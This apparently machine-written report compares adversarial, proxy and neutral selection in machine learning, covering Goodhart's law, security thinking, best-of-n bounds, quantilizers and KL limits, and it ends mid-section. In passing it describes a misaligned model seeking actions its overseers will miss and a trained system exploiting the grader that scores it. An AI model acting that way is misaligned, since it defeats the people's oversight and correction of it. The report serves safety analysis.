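# Adversarial and Non-Adversarial Selection in Machine Learning, and When to Assume the Worst Case

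## What is being selected, and what "worst case" means

Many machine learning procedures pick one candidate from a large set, such as a setting of a network's parameters, an answer to a question, or a case to test a system on. Some, like an attacker's search, favour candidates that make the system fail. Others only try to lower a score, and reach failures by accident or because the score is a flawed measure of what people want. How much a rare failure matters depends on which kind of search is used.

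Suppose a program crashes on one input in a trillion. If it receives a million inputs a day, and their source has no bearing on the crash, the first crash will come after about 2,700 years on average. Someone who wants to crash the program can read the code, find a line that mishandles some odd value, and work back to an input that carries the value to that line, which may take only an afternoon.

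Software testers use both methods. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs, and its simplest form samples them at random. According to *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018), random fuzzers find shallow bugs quickly but take an extremely long time to find deeply nested ones. Tools that analyze the source code can instead solve for an input that reaches a chosen branch, but they become less effective as programs grow.

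A line of code can run millions of times without receiving the input that breaks it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for encoding and decoding video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the line fails only when a single frame has tens of thousands of slices, and real video has a handful per frame. Anthropic was describing its own product, and its researchers did not rate this flaw as critical, but FFmpeg's maintainers have since patched it, so its existence is not in dispute.

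### Models, losses and gradient descent

A model, in this field, is a function with adjustable numbers in it. The numbers are its parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, use the example of a program that decides whether a document is about politics. The developers collect n documents, turn each into a list of features x (which words occur in it, for instance), and attach the right label y, which is 1 for politics and −1 for anything else. The obvious score for a candidate function h is its error rate on those examples:

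error(h) = (number of examples where h(x) differs from y) / n

This score changes in jumps, which makes it hard to improve by small steps. Developers therefore replace it with a smooth penalty, called the loss. One common choice is log(1 + exp(−h·y)), where h is now a number whose sign gives the model's answer and whose size gives its confidence. The penalty is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows steadily as the model becomes more confident in a wrong one.

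Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way of lowering the loss of a neural network, a model that passes its input through many layers of simple operations. Each step begins with a small random batch of examples. The computer works out the gradient, which records for every parameter how the loss on that batch would change if the parameter moved slightly, and then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

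new parameters = old parameters − (step size × average gradient on the batch)

The process repeats many times. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of examples. The strict form of the method uses one example at a time, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents the small batch as a compromise between the low computation needed for a single example and the stability of the full dataset. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the loss as what defines "good" and "bad" for the network, and nothing else defines them during training.

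Under that definition, a low loss rules out some functions but doesn't determine which one is selected. Bottou and his co-authors consider a function that memorises the training set, returning the right label for every document in it and an arbitrary label for every other document. This function has zero training error, but so does one that has learned to recognise political writing. Developers guard against memorisation by holding some examples back from training. They compare the remaining candidates on a validation set, choose the best, and test it on a third set that wasn't used to choose it. The third set is needed because the function was chosen for its high validation score, so that score is partly luck.

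### The two questions

A selection process is any procedure that picks one candidate from a set, and training is one example. Besides the set of candidates, describing a selection process requires a base distribution P, a failure set B, and a distribution Q. P gives the probability of each candidate if it were drawn without regard to its score. B contains the candidates whose selection would count as a failure. Q gives the probability that the process selects each candidate.

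The average-case question is how large Q(B) is, where Q(B) is the probability that the selected candidate lies in the failure set B, or the sum of Q(x) over all x in B. For the crashing program, P(B) is one in a trillion whoever chooses the inputs. Q(B) is also one in a trillion for each input from ordinary users, but it may be close to 1 with a competent attacker.

The worst-case question is whether the selection process can reach any candidate in B. The answer does not depend on how many bad candidates there are.

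"Reach" is ambiguous here. If a candidate is reachable whenever its probability is above zero, then random typing can reach everything. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example. A system takes one kilobyte of input, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, it would not meet a bad one before the end of the universe, even though every bad input has a probability above zero.

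Reachability is more useful when defined relative to a particular selector's time, access and skill. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of a phone app with a vulnerability that only a low battery exposes. A fuzzer that cannot generate system events will never find it, and any statistical guarantee from that fuzzer does not cover it. The phone's owner can trigger it by letting the battery run low. A worst case is always the worst outcome over some set of permitted moves, and two analysts can disagree about the same system simply because they permit different moves.

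Each question has its own style of planning. The worst-case assumption means planning as if any reachable failure will occur, while the average-case assumption means planning according to how probable failures are under a stated distribution. The two lead to similar plans when most candidates are bad, so the dispute is over sets of failures that are small but reachable.

Planning by probabilities can still be strict. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company for which one self-driving car crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without a fault. A crash rate above 10⁻⁸ per mile would be too high for the company to deploy the car.

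### What would answer them

A tester can answer the average-case question by sampling candidates as they will occur in use and calculating the fraction that fail. This takes many trials when failures are rare. Uesato and colleagues point out that being confident the failure rate is below some small number ε takes at least 1/ε trials, which for the car means 100 million miles of test driving. But a system that fails at exactly the rate ε gets through 1/ε trials without a failure about 37% of the time, so a tester who wants 95% confidence needs roughly three times as many.

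The count also has to match the scale of use. If a language model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a billion, it will almost certainly pass a test of ten thousand requests, but it will probably give several such answers in a deployment that handles several billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries seen in testing to query volumes up to a thousand times larger. In software testing, *STADS* (2018) offers a related method, which estimates the chance that the next random input will reveal behaviour nobody has seen yet. If that chance is one in a million, the tester can expect to generate about a million more inputs before the next discovery.

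A single example is enough to answer the worst-case question if the answer is yes. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, treat the two tasks separately, as "risk estimation" and "failure search". In one experiment, they trained simulated humanoid figures to stand without falling. With starting postures drawn from the usual distribution, the median agent took about 110,000 episodes to produce a fall. For the search, the researchers trained a second network to predict falls, using records from earlier in training, when the agents fell more often. They then drew many starting postures, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until it fell. This took a median of 33 episodes. Both figures are correct, but a safety case that quoted only one would be misleading.

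A failure found by directed search shows that B can be reached, but by itself it is almost no evidence about Q(B) in ordinary use. The researchers estimated the ordinary failure rate from directed trials by weighting each trial by the probability that normal use would have produced its starting posture, divided by the probability that their search would have. This only works if one knows how the search was skewed.

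Establishing a "no" to the worst-case question is much harder, because it requires a proof or a check of every reachable candidate. A search that finds nothing, as searches of FFmpeg did for sixteen years, is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how the searcher compares with whoever searches next.

### Four objects of selection

So far the candidates for selection have mostly been inputs. People in AI safety use the same vocabulary for other things, and switching between them without saying so causes a good deal of confusion. For example, a company has people rate a chat assistant's answers. It trains a second model, the grader, to predict those ratings, and then adjusts the assistant's parameters so that its answers score well with the grader. At least four things are selected in this example.

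| Object | Selector | Example from the failure set |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | SGD, then the staff who decide which version to release | Parameters that yield confident falsehoods wherever raters cannot check |
| The plan or action | The assistant, plus any software that draws several answers and keeps the top-scoring one | A persuasive answer that rests on an invented source |
| The input | Users, and the authors of whatever pages and files the assistant reads | A prompt that makes the assistant disclose private data |
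| The training data | Raters, and the people who write and gather the text | A set of ratings that steers medical questions towards one firm's drug |

The first two rows are the easiest to confuse, because the output of one selection becomes the selector in the next. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analyse the case in which a trained model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through options using its own objective. They call this mesa-optimisation, and they ask how the model's objective might differ from the loss used to train it. If the assistant is such a system, it picks its answers by a different standard from the one SGD used to pick the assistant, so we can't infer what the assistant favours from what SGD favours.

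One object can also have several kinds of selector. Most raters are honest and some are tired, and their mistakes lean towards answers that look good, but there could also be a saboteur among them. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, mentions a terrorist who infiltrates the team of labellers and poisons the data. He does not think this is a likely route to catastrophe, though he guesses that there are a hundred others about as plausible. Both kinds of rater produce the same sort of record, a score beside an answer, but they call for different precautions.

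The rows also differ in how well anyone can know the probabilities. A company can estimate them for inputs by sampling from its logs, which may hold many millions of conversations. But it trains few large models from scratch, so it sees only a few draws from the distribution of models that training could produce. Claims about how common bad models are in that distribution therefore rest mostly on theory and on experiments with smaller networks.

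### How the question entered AI safety

The comparison with computer security reached AI safety largely through Yudkowsky. His November 2017 dialogue is between a security professional and a philanthropist who cannot see why secure software should need a separate way of thinking. Much of the professional's argument is that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. In June 2018, Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* extended this claim to any optimisation, hostile or not. A year later, the paper on learned optimisation applied the same scrutiny to the training process itself.

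In a December 2021 post, Shlegeris complained that AI safety researchers often conflate two reasons for expecting the worst. One is that something is optimising against you, as a misaligned model might when it looks for an action its overseers will miss. The other is that most of the candidates you are drawing from happen to be bad, so even an indifferent draw will probably give you one. He had recently caught himself making this mistake about training, where he holds that the risk depends on how common dangerous models are, not on whether any exist.

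In the notation above, the second reason is that P(B) is large. The first concerns what the selector does to P, so it can hold even when P(B) is tiny. Evidence that half of the candidates are harmless would therefore greatly weaken the second argument but would not affect the first.

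## What makes a selection process adversarial

Most people would agree that a hacker is optimising against a system, but it is less clear whether bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug are doing so, or an algorithm that alters a photograph until a computer misreads it. Four criteria for calling a selection process adversarial are plausible: the selector intends harm, its score rises when the system fails, it has information about the system's weaknesses, or it adapts to defences.

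### Intent to harm

The word "adversary" ordinarily implies intent, and checking for intent classifies some cases correctly. A cosmic ray that crashes a computer by flipping one bit in its memory is not an adversary, because nothing chose that bit for its importance, and the next ray is just as likely to hit a bit that doesn't matter.

A selection process can be adversarial without any intent behind it, as antibiotic resistance shows. Mutations in bacteria arise whether or not they would help against the drug, much as cosmic rays hit important and unimportant bits alike. But the drug then kills the susceptible strains and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. This is the outcome the doctor was trying to prevent, so the doctor has to plan for it.

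Malice alone does not make a selection process adversarial. Suppose someone who hates a company wants to crash its program but doesn't know how, so they send it one string of random characters. Because the string is random, it is no more likely to cause a crash than if a friend of the company had sent it. People with good intentions can also search for failures very effectively. The DeepMind researchers who looked for postures from which a simulated figure would fall were trying to make such systems safer.

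### A score that rewards failure

In both the DeepMind search and the spread of resistance, a candidate does well because it is a failure from someone's point of view. One way to check for this is to imagine removing every failing candidate and ask whether the selector could still get a high score. A burglar choosing a way into a house could not, because he gains nothing if every door and window holds. The bacteria could not succeed either if the drug killed every strain.

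The check also works for an algorithm. An image classifier is a model that assigns a label to a picture. Training holds the pictures fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and change the picture to raise the loss:

new pixels = old pixels + (step size × gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels)

The attacker usually limits the total change to the image so that a person still sees the same object. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes training and attack as two stages, in which gradient-based optimisation first finds a network with a low loss, and an adversary then uses the same kind of optimisation to find images on which the loss is high. If no permitted change fools the classifier, even the attacker's best image still gets the right label.

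This search is adversarial because of its objective. Both stages use the same kind of algorithm, and the sign in the update is not essential either. Replacing the plus with a minus would produce a picture that the classifier labels correctly with even more confidence, but an attacker who wants the classifier to take a cat for a dog can also use a minus sign, by descending the loss computed for the label "dog". The weaknesses the search finds need not have a hostile origin. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, attribute them to patterns in the data that predict the label well but are brittle. Ordinary training favours these patterns because a network that uses them gets a lower loss.

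Factory managers are a harder case. Suppose a ministry pays a nail factory by the number of nails, and the managers make tiny, useless ones. They do this because tiny nails take less steel. If useless nails were impossible to make, the managers could still meet the quota with useful ones by using more steel. This changes if the ministry sets the quota so high that no honest output could reach it. The managers can then meet it only with useless nails or false reports, so they are selecting for failure even though their motives haven't changed.

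Another example is an online game with a bug that lets players duplicate gold. Most of the players who use it want gold, and many would go back to earning it if the developers fixed the bug. A few enjoy breaking games and compete to find new ways to do it, so a fix would only send them looking for the next bug. Both groups use the bug in the same way, and neither means any harm. But they respond differently to a fix, and that difference is what the developers most need to know.

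A score that rewards failure is therefore necessary for adversarial selection, and it is sufficient if the score determines which candidate is selected. The person who sent random characters did not meet that condition, because they had a goal but no way to use it to choose what to send.

### Knowledge of weaknesses

Knowledge of a system's weak points makes an adversarial search much faster, but a process can be adversarial without it, as when bacteria become resistant to drugs they know nothing about. Such knowledge also isn't enough to make a process adversarial, since the maintainers of a program usually know more about its weak points than most attackers do and use what they know to decide what to fix.

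Security researchers grade attackers by how much they know about the target. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 post about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems, applies these grades to a main system that might exploit its helper. With black-box knowledge, the main system has only a general idea of how the helper might evaluate it. With gray-box knowledge, it can also send the helper queries and see the results. With white-box knowledge, it has the helper's parameters and source code. Simple gradient ascent on pixels needs white-box access because the attacker has to compute the gradient. But the post warns against relying on secrecy, since human researchers have carried out many black-box attacks without any trial queries.

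### Adaptation to defences

Adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a selection process to be adversarial. A computer worm that tries the same exploit on every machine it reaches is adversarial, though it never changes. A clerk who learns to avoid the menu that crashes an old program is adapting, but in a way that makes failures rarer. When an adversarial selector does adapt, a defence's past success is a poor guide to whether it will keep working.

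Bacteria adapt without any model of the drug. New strains descend from the survivors of the last treatment, so the population changes as the treatment changes, but enormous numbers of bacteria die in the process. An adversarial selector that models the defence and adapts to it is a strategic adversary. A burglar, for example, can see a new lock from the street and go round to the back without trying the front door. A selector that can predict how a defence will respond needs fewer failed attempts, which are often the defender's only warning.

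### Neutral, proxy and adversarial selection

The remaining distinctions are about how the score relates to failure. In neutral selection, the score is statistically independent of failure. In proxy selection, the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, so some failures may score well even though the selector isn't looking for them. In adversarial selection, failure itself raises the score. The names for these three types are coined in this report.

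| Kind of selection | What the score has to do with failure | If every failing candidate were removed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | The remaining candidates would compete as before | Cosmic-ray bit flip |
| Proxy | It measures something people want, with errors | The selector could still score well | Managers with a reachable quota, players who want gold |
| Adversarial | Failure earns the score | The selector could not score well | Bacteria under an antibiotic, gradient ascent on a classifier's loss |
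| Adversarial, with a strategic adversary | Failure earns the score, and the selector models the defence | The selector could not score well, and would look for failures nobody had thought of | Burglar |

The classification depends on the failure in question. Training a chat assistant on people's ratings is proxy selection with respect to confident falsehoods, because raters sometimes reward them. The same training may be close to neutral with respect to a fault that appears only on dates after 2040, because no rater will see it.

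The boundary between proxy and adversarial selection is blurry. As a game's developers reduce the gold that honest play earns, the highest-scoring strategies increasingly involve bugs, until a player who wants gold behaves much like one who wants to break the game. The developers can reverse this by changing what earns gold, but that doesn't work on a player whose reward is breaking the game.

### Goodhart's law

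Proxy selection has its own literature, under the name Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only observe a metric M, and keeps the candidates whose M is above some threshold.

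Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the metric M equals the goal value G plus noise, where G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. A candidate with a metric of 4 has an expected goal value of 2, because on average half of a high score is noise. Any inexact metric has this problem. But a higher threshold still gives a higher average G, so the winner is, on average, worse than its score suggests but better than a random pick. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is not Goodhart's law, since the metric is no worse a guide among the top candidates than it was before selection. The objection seems right for this simple model, in which stronger selection makes poor candidates rarer.

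In the extremal kind, selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. The metric may be a simplification, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, which becomes inaccurate further along. Or the world may work differently at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit, so a given reading no longer corresponds to the usual amount of damage. In extremal cases, stronger selection can make bad candidates more common.

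The causal kind occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the link between metric and goal. A builder who uses wind measurements to decide where to put windmills slows the wind by building them. A teacher who alters students' marks raises the metric without improving their learning.

These three kinds need only one actor with an imperfect measure, so they belong to proxy selection. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim calls the regressional and extremal kinds mistakes of over-optimisation and thinks people should be able to avoid them. That is more plausible for the extremal kind, where stopping earlier helps, than for the regressional kind, where the measure is noisy and one can only expect less from the winner.

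The adversarial kind involves other agents with their own goals, and it covers two different cases. The first is the cobra effect, named for a story in which British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders wanted money and could have earned it by hunting wild snakes, so by the removal test they were doing proxy selection, like the nail managers.

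The other is what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, and their simplest model of it shows how a strategic adversary can exploit knowledge of the defence. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an error X. An agent with an unrelated goal, A, acts first and favours candidates with a high value of A × X. Suppose A and X are independent and each is as likely to be negative as positive. A high product can come from two large positive numbers or two large negative ones, so half of the favoured candidates are bad for the agent. The regulator then keeps the candidates with high metrics, which tend to have a large positive X. Among those, a high product means a high A, so the regulator's own filter in effect removes the candidates that the agent did not want.

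The agent would gain nothing without the regulator's error, so this selection is adversarial by the removal test. The agent need not wish to hurt the regulator. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the energy company Enron as a real example. Some electricity markets set prices by a known calculation, and an owner of power plants or lines can manipulate the result by choosing when to schedule maintenance. Enron did this legally. Manheim's definition of a failure between several agents allows for malice but does not require it.

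*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also objects that the adversarial category is very broad, and that its definition refers to agents while those of the regressional and extremal categories are statistical. Manheim replied, agreeing that the category was less clear than the others and needed more work. Classifying by what the score rewards makes the category somewhat clearer, because it separates the cobra breeders from the strategic agent. It also classifies gradient ascent on pixels as adversarial, whether or not the algorithm counts as an agent.

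### The security mindset

Computer security is the field with the most practice against strategic adversaries. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) uses a toy ant farm to illustrate how its practitioners think. The farm came with a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and the company mailed the ants there. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier, a security expert, was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

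In another of his examples, a student at the University of Washington picked up her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. She wondered who else could have driven the car away, though most owners would be pleased with the easy service. Schneier generalises that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

Several readers commented under the essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader replied that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood weakening the soil under a building or lightning striking a power line, while security people study failures that somebody has engineered. The same reader added that unintelligent failures are often far more likely, which is a fair warning against treating every risk as an attack.

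In his dialogue for MIRI, Yudkowsky divides the mindset into two skills, a division he describes as his own. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking them. For example, a programmer who worries that someone will steal the password file encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. The deeper skill is to find the assumptions behind a claim of safety and rely on as few of them as possible. A programmer with this skill stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but cannot turn back into one. The system's safety then no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

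The deeper skill is useful even without an attacker. According to the dialogue, the developers of the operating system OpenBSD treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, even if no one has shown how to exploit it. They do this because a crash proves that some belief about the code is false, and nobody knows what else follows from the mistake. This has made the system unusually robust as well as secure.

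Bacteria evolve resistance through selection with no mind behind it, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. But his one-kilobyte example compares only inputs unrelated to misbehaviour with inputs selected for it, and proxy selection fits neither description. Training a classifier is also optimisation, yet it makes most of the classifier's mistakes rarer. Whether to expect the worst therefore depends on how many of the top-scoring candidates are failures, as well as on how strong the optimisation is.

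Yudkowsky concludes that AI designers should never let a system run a search that would hurt them if it found something, even if they expect it to find nothing. If a system would do damage after discovering a new capability, he would rather change the system than bet that it won't discover one.

### Pope's objection

Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that computer security is a poor guide to machine learning, and gives two main reasons.

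Neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a secure system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, or join parts of different models without retraining. Swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense and sometimes a serious security hole. The findings about networks suggest that small mistakes in building one are often forgivable, but they concern something close to neutral selection, because nobody picked the swapped layers for the damage they would do. Image classifiers can withstand a good deal of random noise and still fail on a much smaller change that an attacker has chosen.

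The other reason is that training has no adversary. Pope writes that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none of them, because attackers adapt. But a technique that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent will not change to defeat it. The 99% is a share of attempts to train a model, not of inputs to a finished model, where hostile users could search for the other 1%. Pope acknowledges this weakness, and notes that ChatGPT at the time followed OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever prompter.

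Much of the dispute is about the word "adversarial". Yudkowsky does not claim that gradient descent has a mind or ill intent. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and notes that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating one but expects this to be much harder than Pope does. Yudkowsky calls any selection that isn't neutral adversarial, whereas Pope uses the word only for selection by a strategic adversary. Training is mostly proxy selection, which is adversarial in Yudkowsky's sense but not in Pope's, so each can describe it correctly in his own terms while appearing to contradict the other.

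Pope and Yudkowsky do disagree in substance about how much effort should go into checking assumptions when nobody is attacking. Pope's point about adversaries doesn't count against the deeper skill Yudkowsky describes, because a false assumption can cause a failure without an attacker. Pope's point about tolerance is more relevant here, since errors do less damage in a forgiving system. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* adds that security professionals credit a proposed failure only when someone can demonstrate it. This is true of part of the profession, but OpenBSD's policy on crashes shows that another part fixes anomalies without waiting for an exploit.

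Another real disagreement is about whether training favours exploiting flaws. Pope is right that gradient descent does not study the developers' safeguards. But when a grader supplies the training signal, training reinforces an answer the grader overrates as much as one that deserves the same rating. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper that provides its training signal, and less likely to do so if training pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. The "adversary", it says, "might be a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". Pope grants that it is not easy to avoid rewarding bad actions, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know. So a technique that works 99% of the time may well do worse when developers train harder against the same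 grader, because training would select more strongly for answers that benefit from the same grading errors, even if nothing anticipates the defence.

The largest disagreement is over how often training would produce a hostile system. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that AI differs from bridge building because a slightly wrong AI may optimise powerfully for something else, like a bridge that looks for its own weak points and then hides them. Pope answers that a misaligned AI that does not yet exist cannot make today's research adversarial. That is true, but it matters much less if training often produces such systems.

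Yudkowsky pictures the space of possible minds as vast, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope thinks the minds people could build in the near future occupy a small region, nearer to humans than that picture suggests, because developers use similar methods and mostly human text. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. This is some evidence that training explores far less of the space than it could, but it does not show what share of the models in that smaller region would be misaligned.

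## How selection makes rare failures likely

Even if only a tiny share of the candidates are bad, a selector that looks through enough of them may still pick a bad one. *Optimization Amplifies* illustrates this with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that any number above 4 counts as a failure. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, or once in roughly 32,000 draws. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) If the selector takes the largest of a great many draws, the winner almost certainly exceeds 4. With 100,000 draws,

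chance that no draw exceeds 4 = (1 − 0.0000317)^100,000 ≈ 0.04

so the largest draw is a failure about 96% of the time. In the notation of this report, P(B) is 0.003% and Q(B) is 96%.

Garrabrant claims that "any optimization at all" drastically disturbs small probabilities. His example can't establish that, because in it a number fails if it is large, and selection favors large numbers. The result changes if failure has some other relation to the score.

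Suppose the numbers are on cards, and one card in 32,000 has a misprint on the back that is unrelated to its number. A selector who sees only the numbers takes the highest of 100,000 cards. About three of the cards are misprinted, but the chance that the selector takes one of them is still one in 32,000, because the numbers give no information about which cards are misprinted. This is neutral selection, and it does not change the probability of failure, however many cards there are.

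Selection can also make failures rarer. If a draw fails when it is below −4, the larger of two draws fails only when both do, which happens about once in a billion times. So Garrabrant's claim is true only when failures are overrepresented among the high scores.

He could fairly reply that exact independence is unusual, and that strong selection magnifies slight dependence. Another of his examples supports this. Someone draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is near 1 about 51% of the time and near 0 otherwise. With a thousand draws, it is near 1 about 93% of the time, and with ten thousand, almost always. If the numbers are scored by their distance from 0.501 instead, the winner is near 0 just as often. A tester who compared the two scores using ten draws would hardly notice a difference, but under strong selection they pick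 numbers at opposite ends of the range.

### The n-fold bound

When the candidates are random draws from the base distribution, there is a simple limit on how much selection can do. A selector can't pick a failure that isn't among the draws. The chance that at least one of n independent draws is a failure is 1 − (1 − P(B))^n, which is never more than n times P(B). Therefore

Q(B) ≤ n × P(B)

Selecting the highest-scoring of n answers makes a failure at most n times as likely, whatever the score, even if an attacker designed it. If one answer in a million is a failure, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is a failure at most 0.1% of the time. Over a million questions, a company would expect one failure without selection and up to a thousand with it.

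The same limit holds for each candidate, so choosing the best of n has a selection strength of at most n. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact probabilities for the case without ties. Let F(y) be the chance that a random draw scores no higher than candidate y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then picks y with probability F(y)^n − G(y)^n. Since F(y) − G(y) equals P(y), the chance that a single draw is y, this probability is at most n × P(y), and it comes close to that limit only for candidates near the top of the ranking.

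When failures differ in severity, the highest expected loss a selector of strength n can cause is the average loss over the worst 1/n of the candidates. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The bound becomes useless once n reaches 1/P(B), as it does with Garrabrant's numbers and 100,000 draws. It also fails when earlier results guide later tries. For example, a combination lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations, and only one opens it. Someone who tries 60 random combinations has a 0.006% chance of opening it. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 60 tries are always enough, because they can solve one dial at a time. Gradient descent gets similar feedback at every step, so the number of training steps does not bound its selection strength.

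### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, made a limit on selection strength the basis of a design for AI systems, which she called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the base proportions within that fraction:

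Q(x) = P(x) / q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for the rest

A q-quantilizer has a selection strength of 1/q. If costs are never negative, a 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the top tenth, has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

MIRI illustrates the danger with a system built to make money on the stock market, whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. Suppose that one in a million of the plans a human trader might come up with would crash the market, and that those plans would make the most money. A profit-maximising system would choose one of them every time. A 0.01-quantilizer would choose one at most once in 10,000 decisions, however profitable the crash.

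Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility, because a quantilizer raises the probability of each of the best actions as far as the limit allows. Choosing the best of 1,000 draws obeys the same limit as a 0.001-quantilizer but reaches it only at the top of the ranking. Its average pick is therefore about 0.1% from the top, compared with 0.05% for the quantilizer. A developer could build the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 actions and choosing at random among the ten best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, which would let a language model supply the base distribution.

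The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If people often do something harmful, a quantilizer that imitates them may do it even more often. A general objection to modest goals is that an agent could meet them by building a second, immodest agent to do the work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such an action is very rare in the base distribution, but that depends on getting the distribution right.

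Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The combination lock shows one way that repetition can weaken the guarantee. If a 0.1-quantilizer sets each of the six dials separately and its utility function favours an open lock, it can pick the correct digit every time, because each correct digit has a base probability of one in ten. It would then always open the lock, even though the full combination has a base probability of one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that picks a whole combination at once has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening the lock. So the designer has to apply the limit to whole plans, which are much harder to sample and score than single steps.

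### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Developers who train language models usually restrain selection in another way, by limiting or penalising the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model they started with:

KL(Q‖P) = sum over all x of Q(x) × log(Q(x) / P(x))

Selection strength is the largest value of the ratio Q(x)/P(x), whereas KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm over candidates drawn from Q, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. KL divergence can therefore be moderate even when the ratio is enormous for a few candidates.

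The standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which for n = 1,000 gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely answers, the true divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one, as with long pieces of text.

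Now suppose a failure has a base probability of one in a million. Best-of-1,000 can raise it to at most 0.1%. If the only restriction is a divergence of 5.91 nats, the way to get the most failures is to multiply the probability of every failure by one large factor and shrink everything else slightly. When failures reach a total probability f, the divergence is

f × log(f / 0.000001) + (1 − f) × log((1 − f) / 0.999999)

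For f = 0.478, this comes to 0.478 × 13.08 + 0.522 × (−0.65) = 6.25 − 0.34 = 5.91. The limit alone therefore permits a failure rate of nearly 50%, almost 500 times what best-of-1,000 permits at the same nominal divergence. Even at a base probability of one in a trillion, the limit permits a failure rate of 23%, while best-of-1,000 permits one in a billion.

Training would not necessarily use its divergence allowance this way. The policy (the model's distribution over answers) that maximises reward minus β times the divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to P(x) × exp(reward(x)/β). To reach 47.8%, failures would need about 13.7β more reward than the other answers, if those all scored the same. Capping the reward would restore the limit on selection strength, because if rewards span a range R, no answer's probability can rise by a factor of more than exp(R/β). Without a cap,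 the safety of a KL penalty depends on how far the grader can overrate an answer.

### Light and heavy tails

The noise model from the discussion of Goodhart's law makes this precise:

score = true value + error

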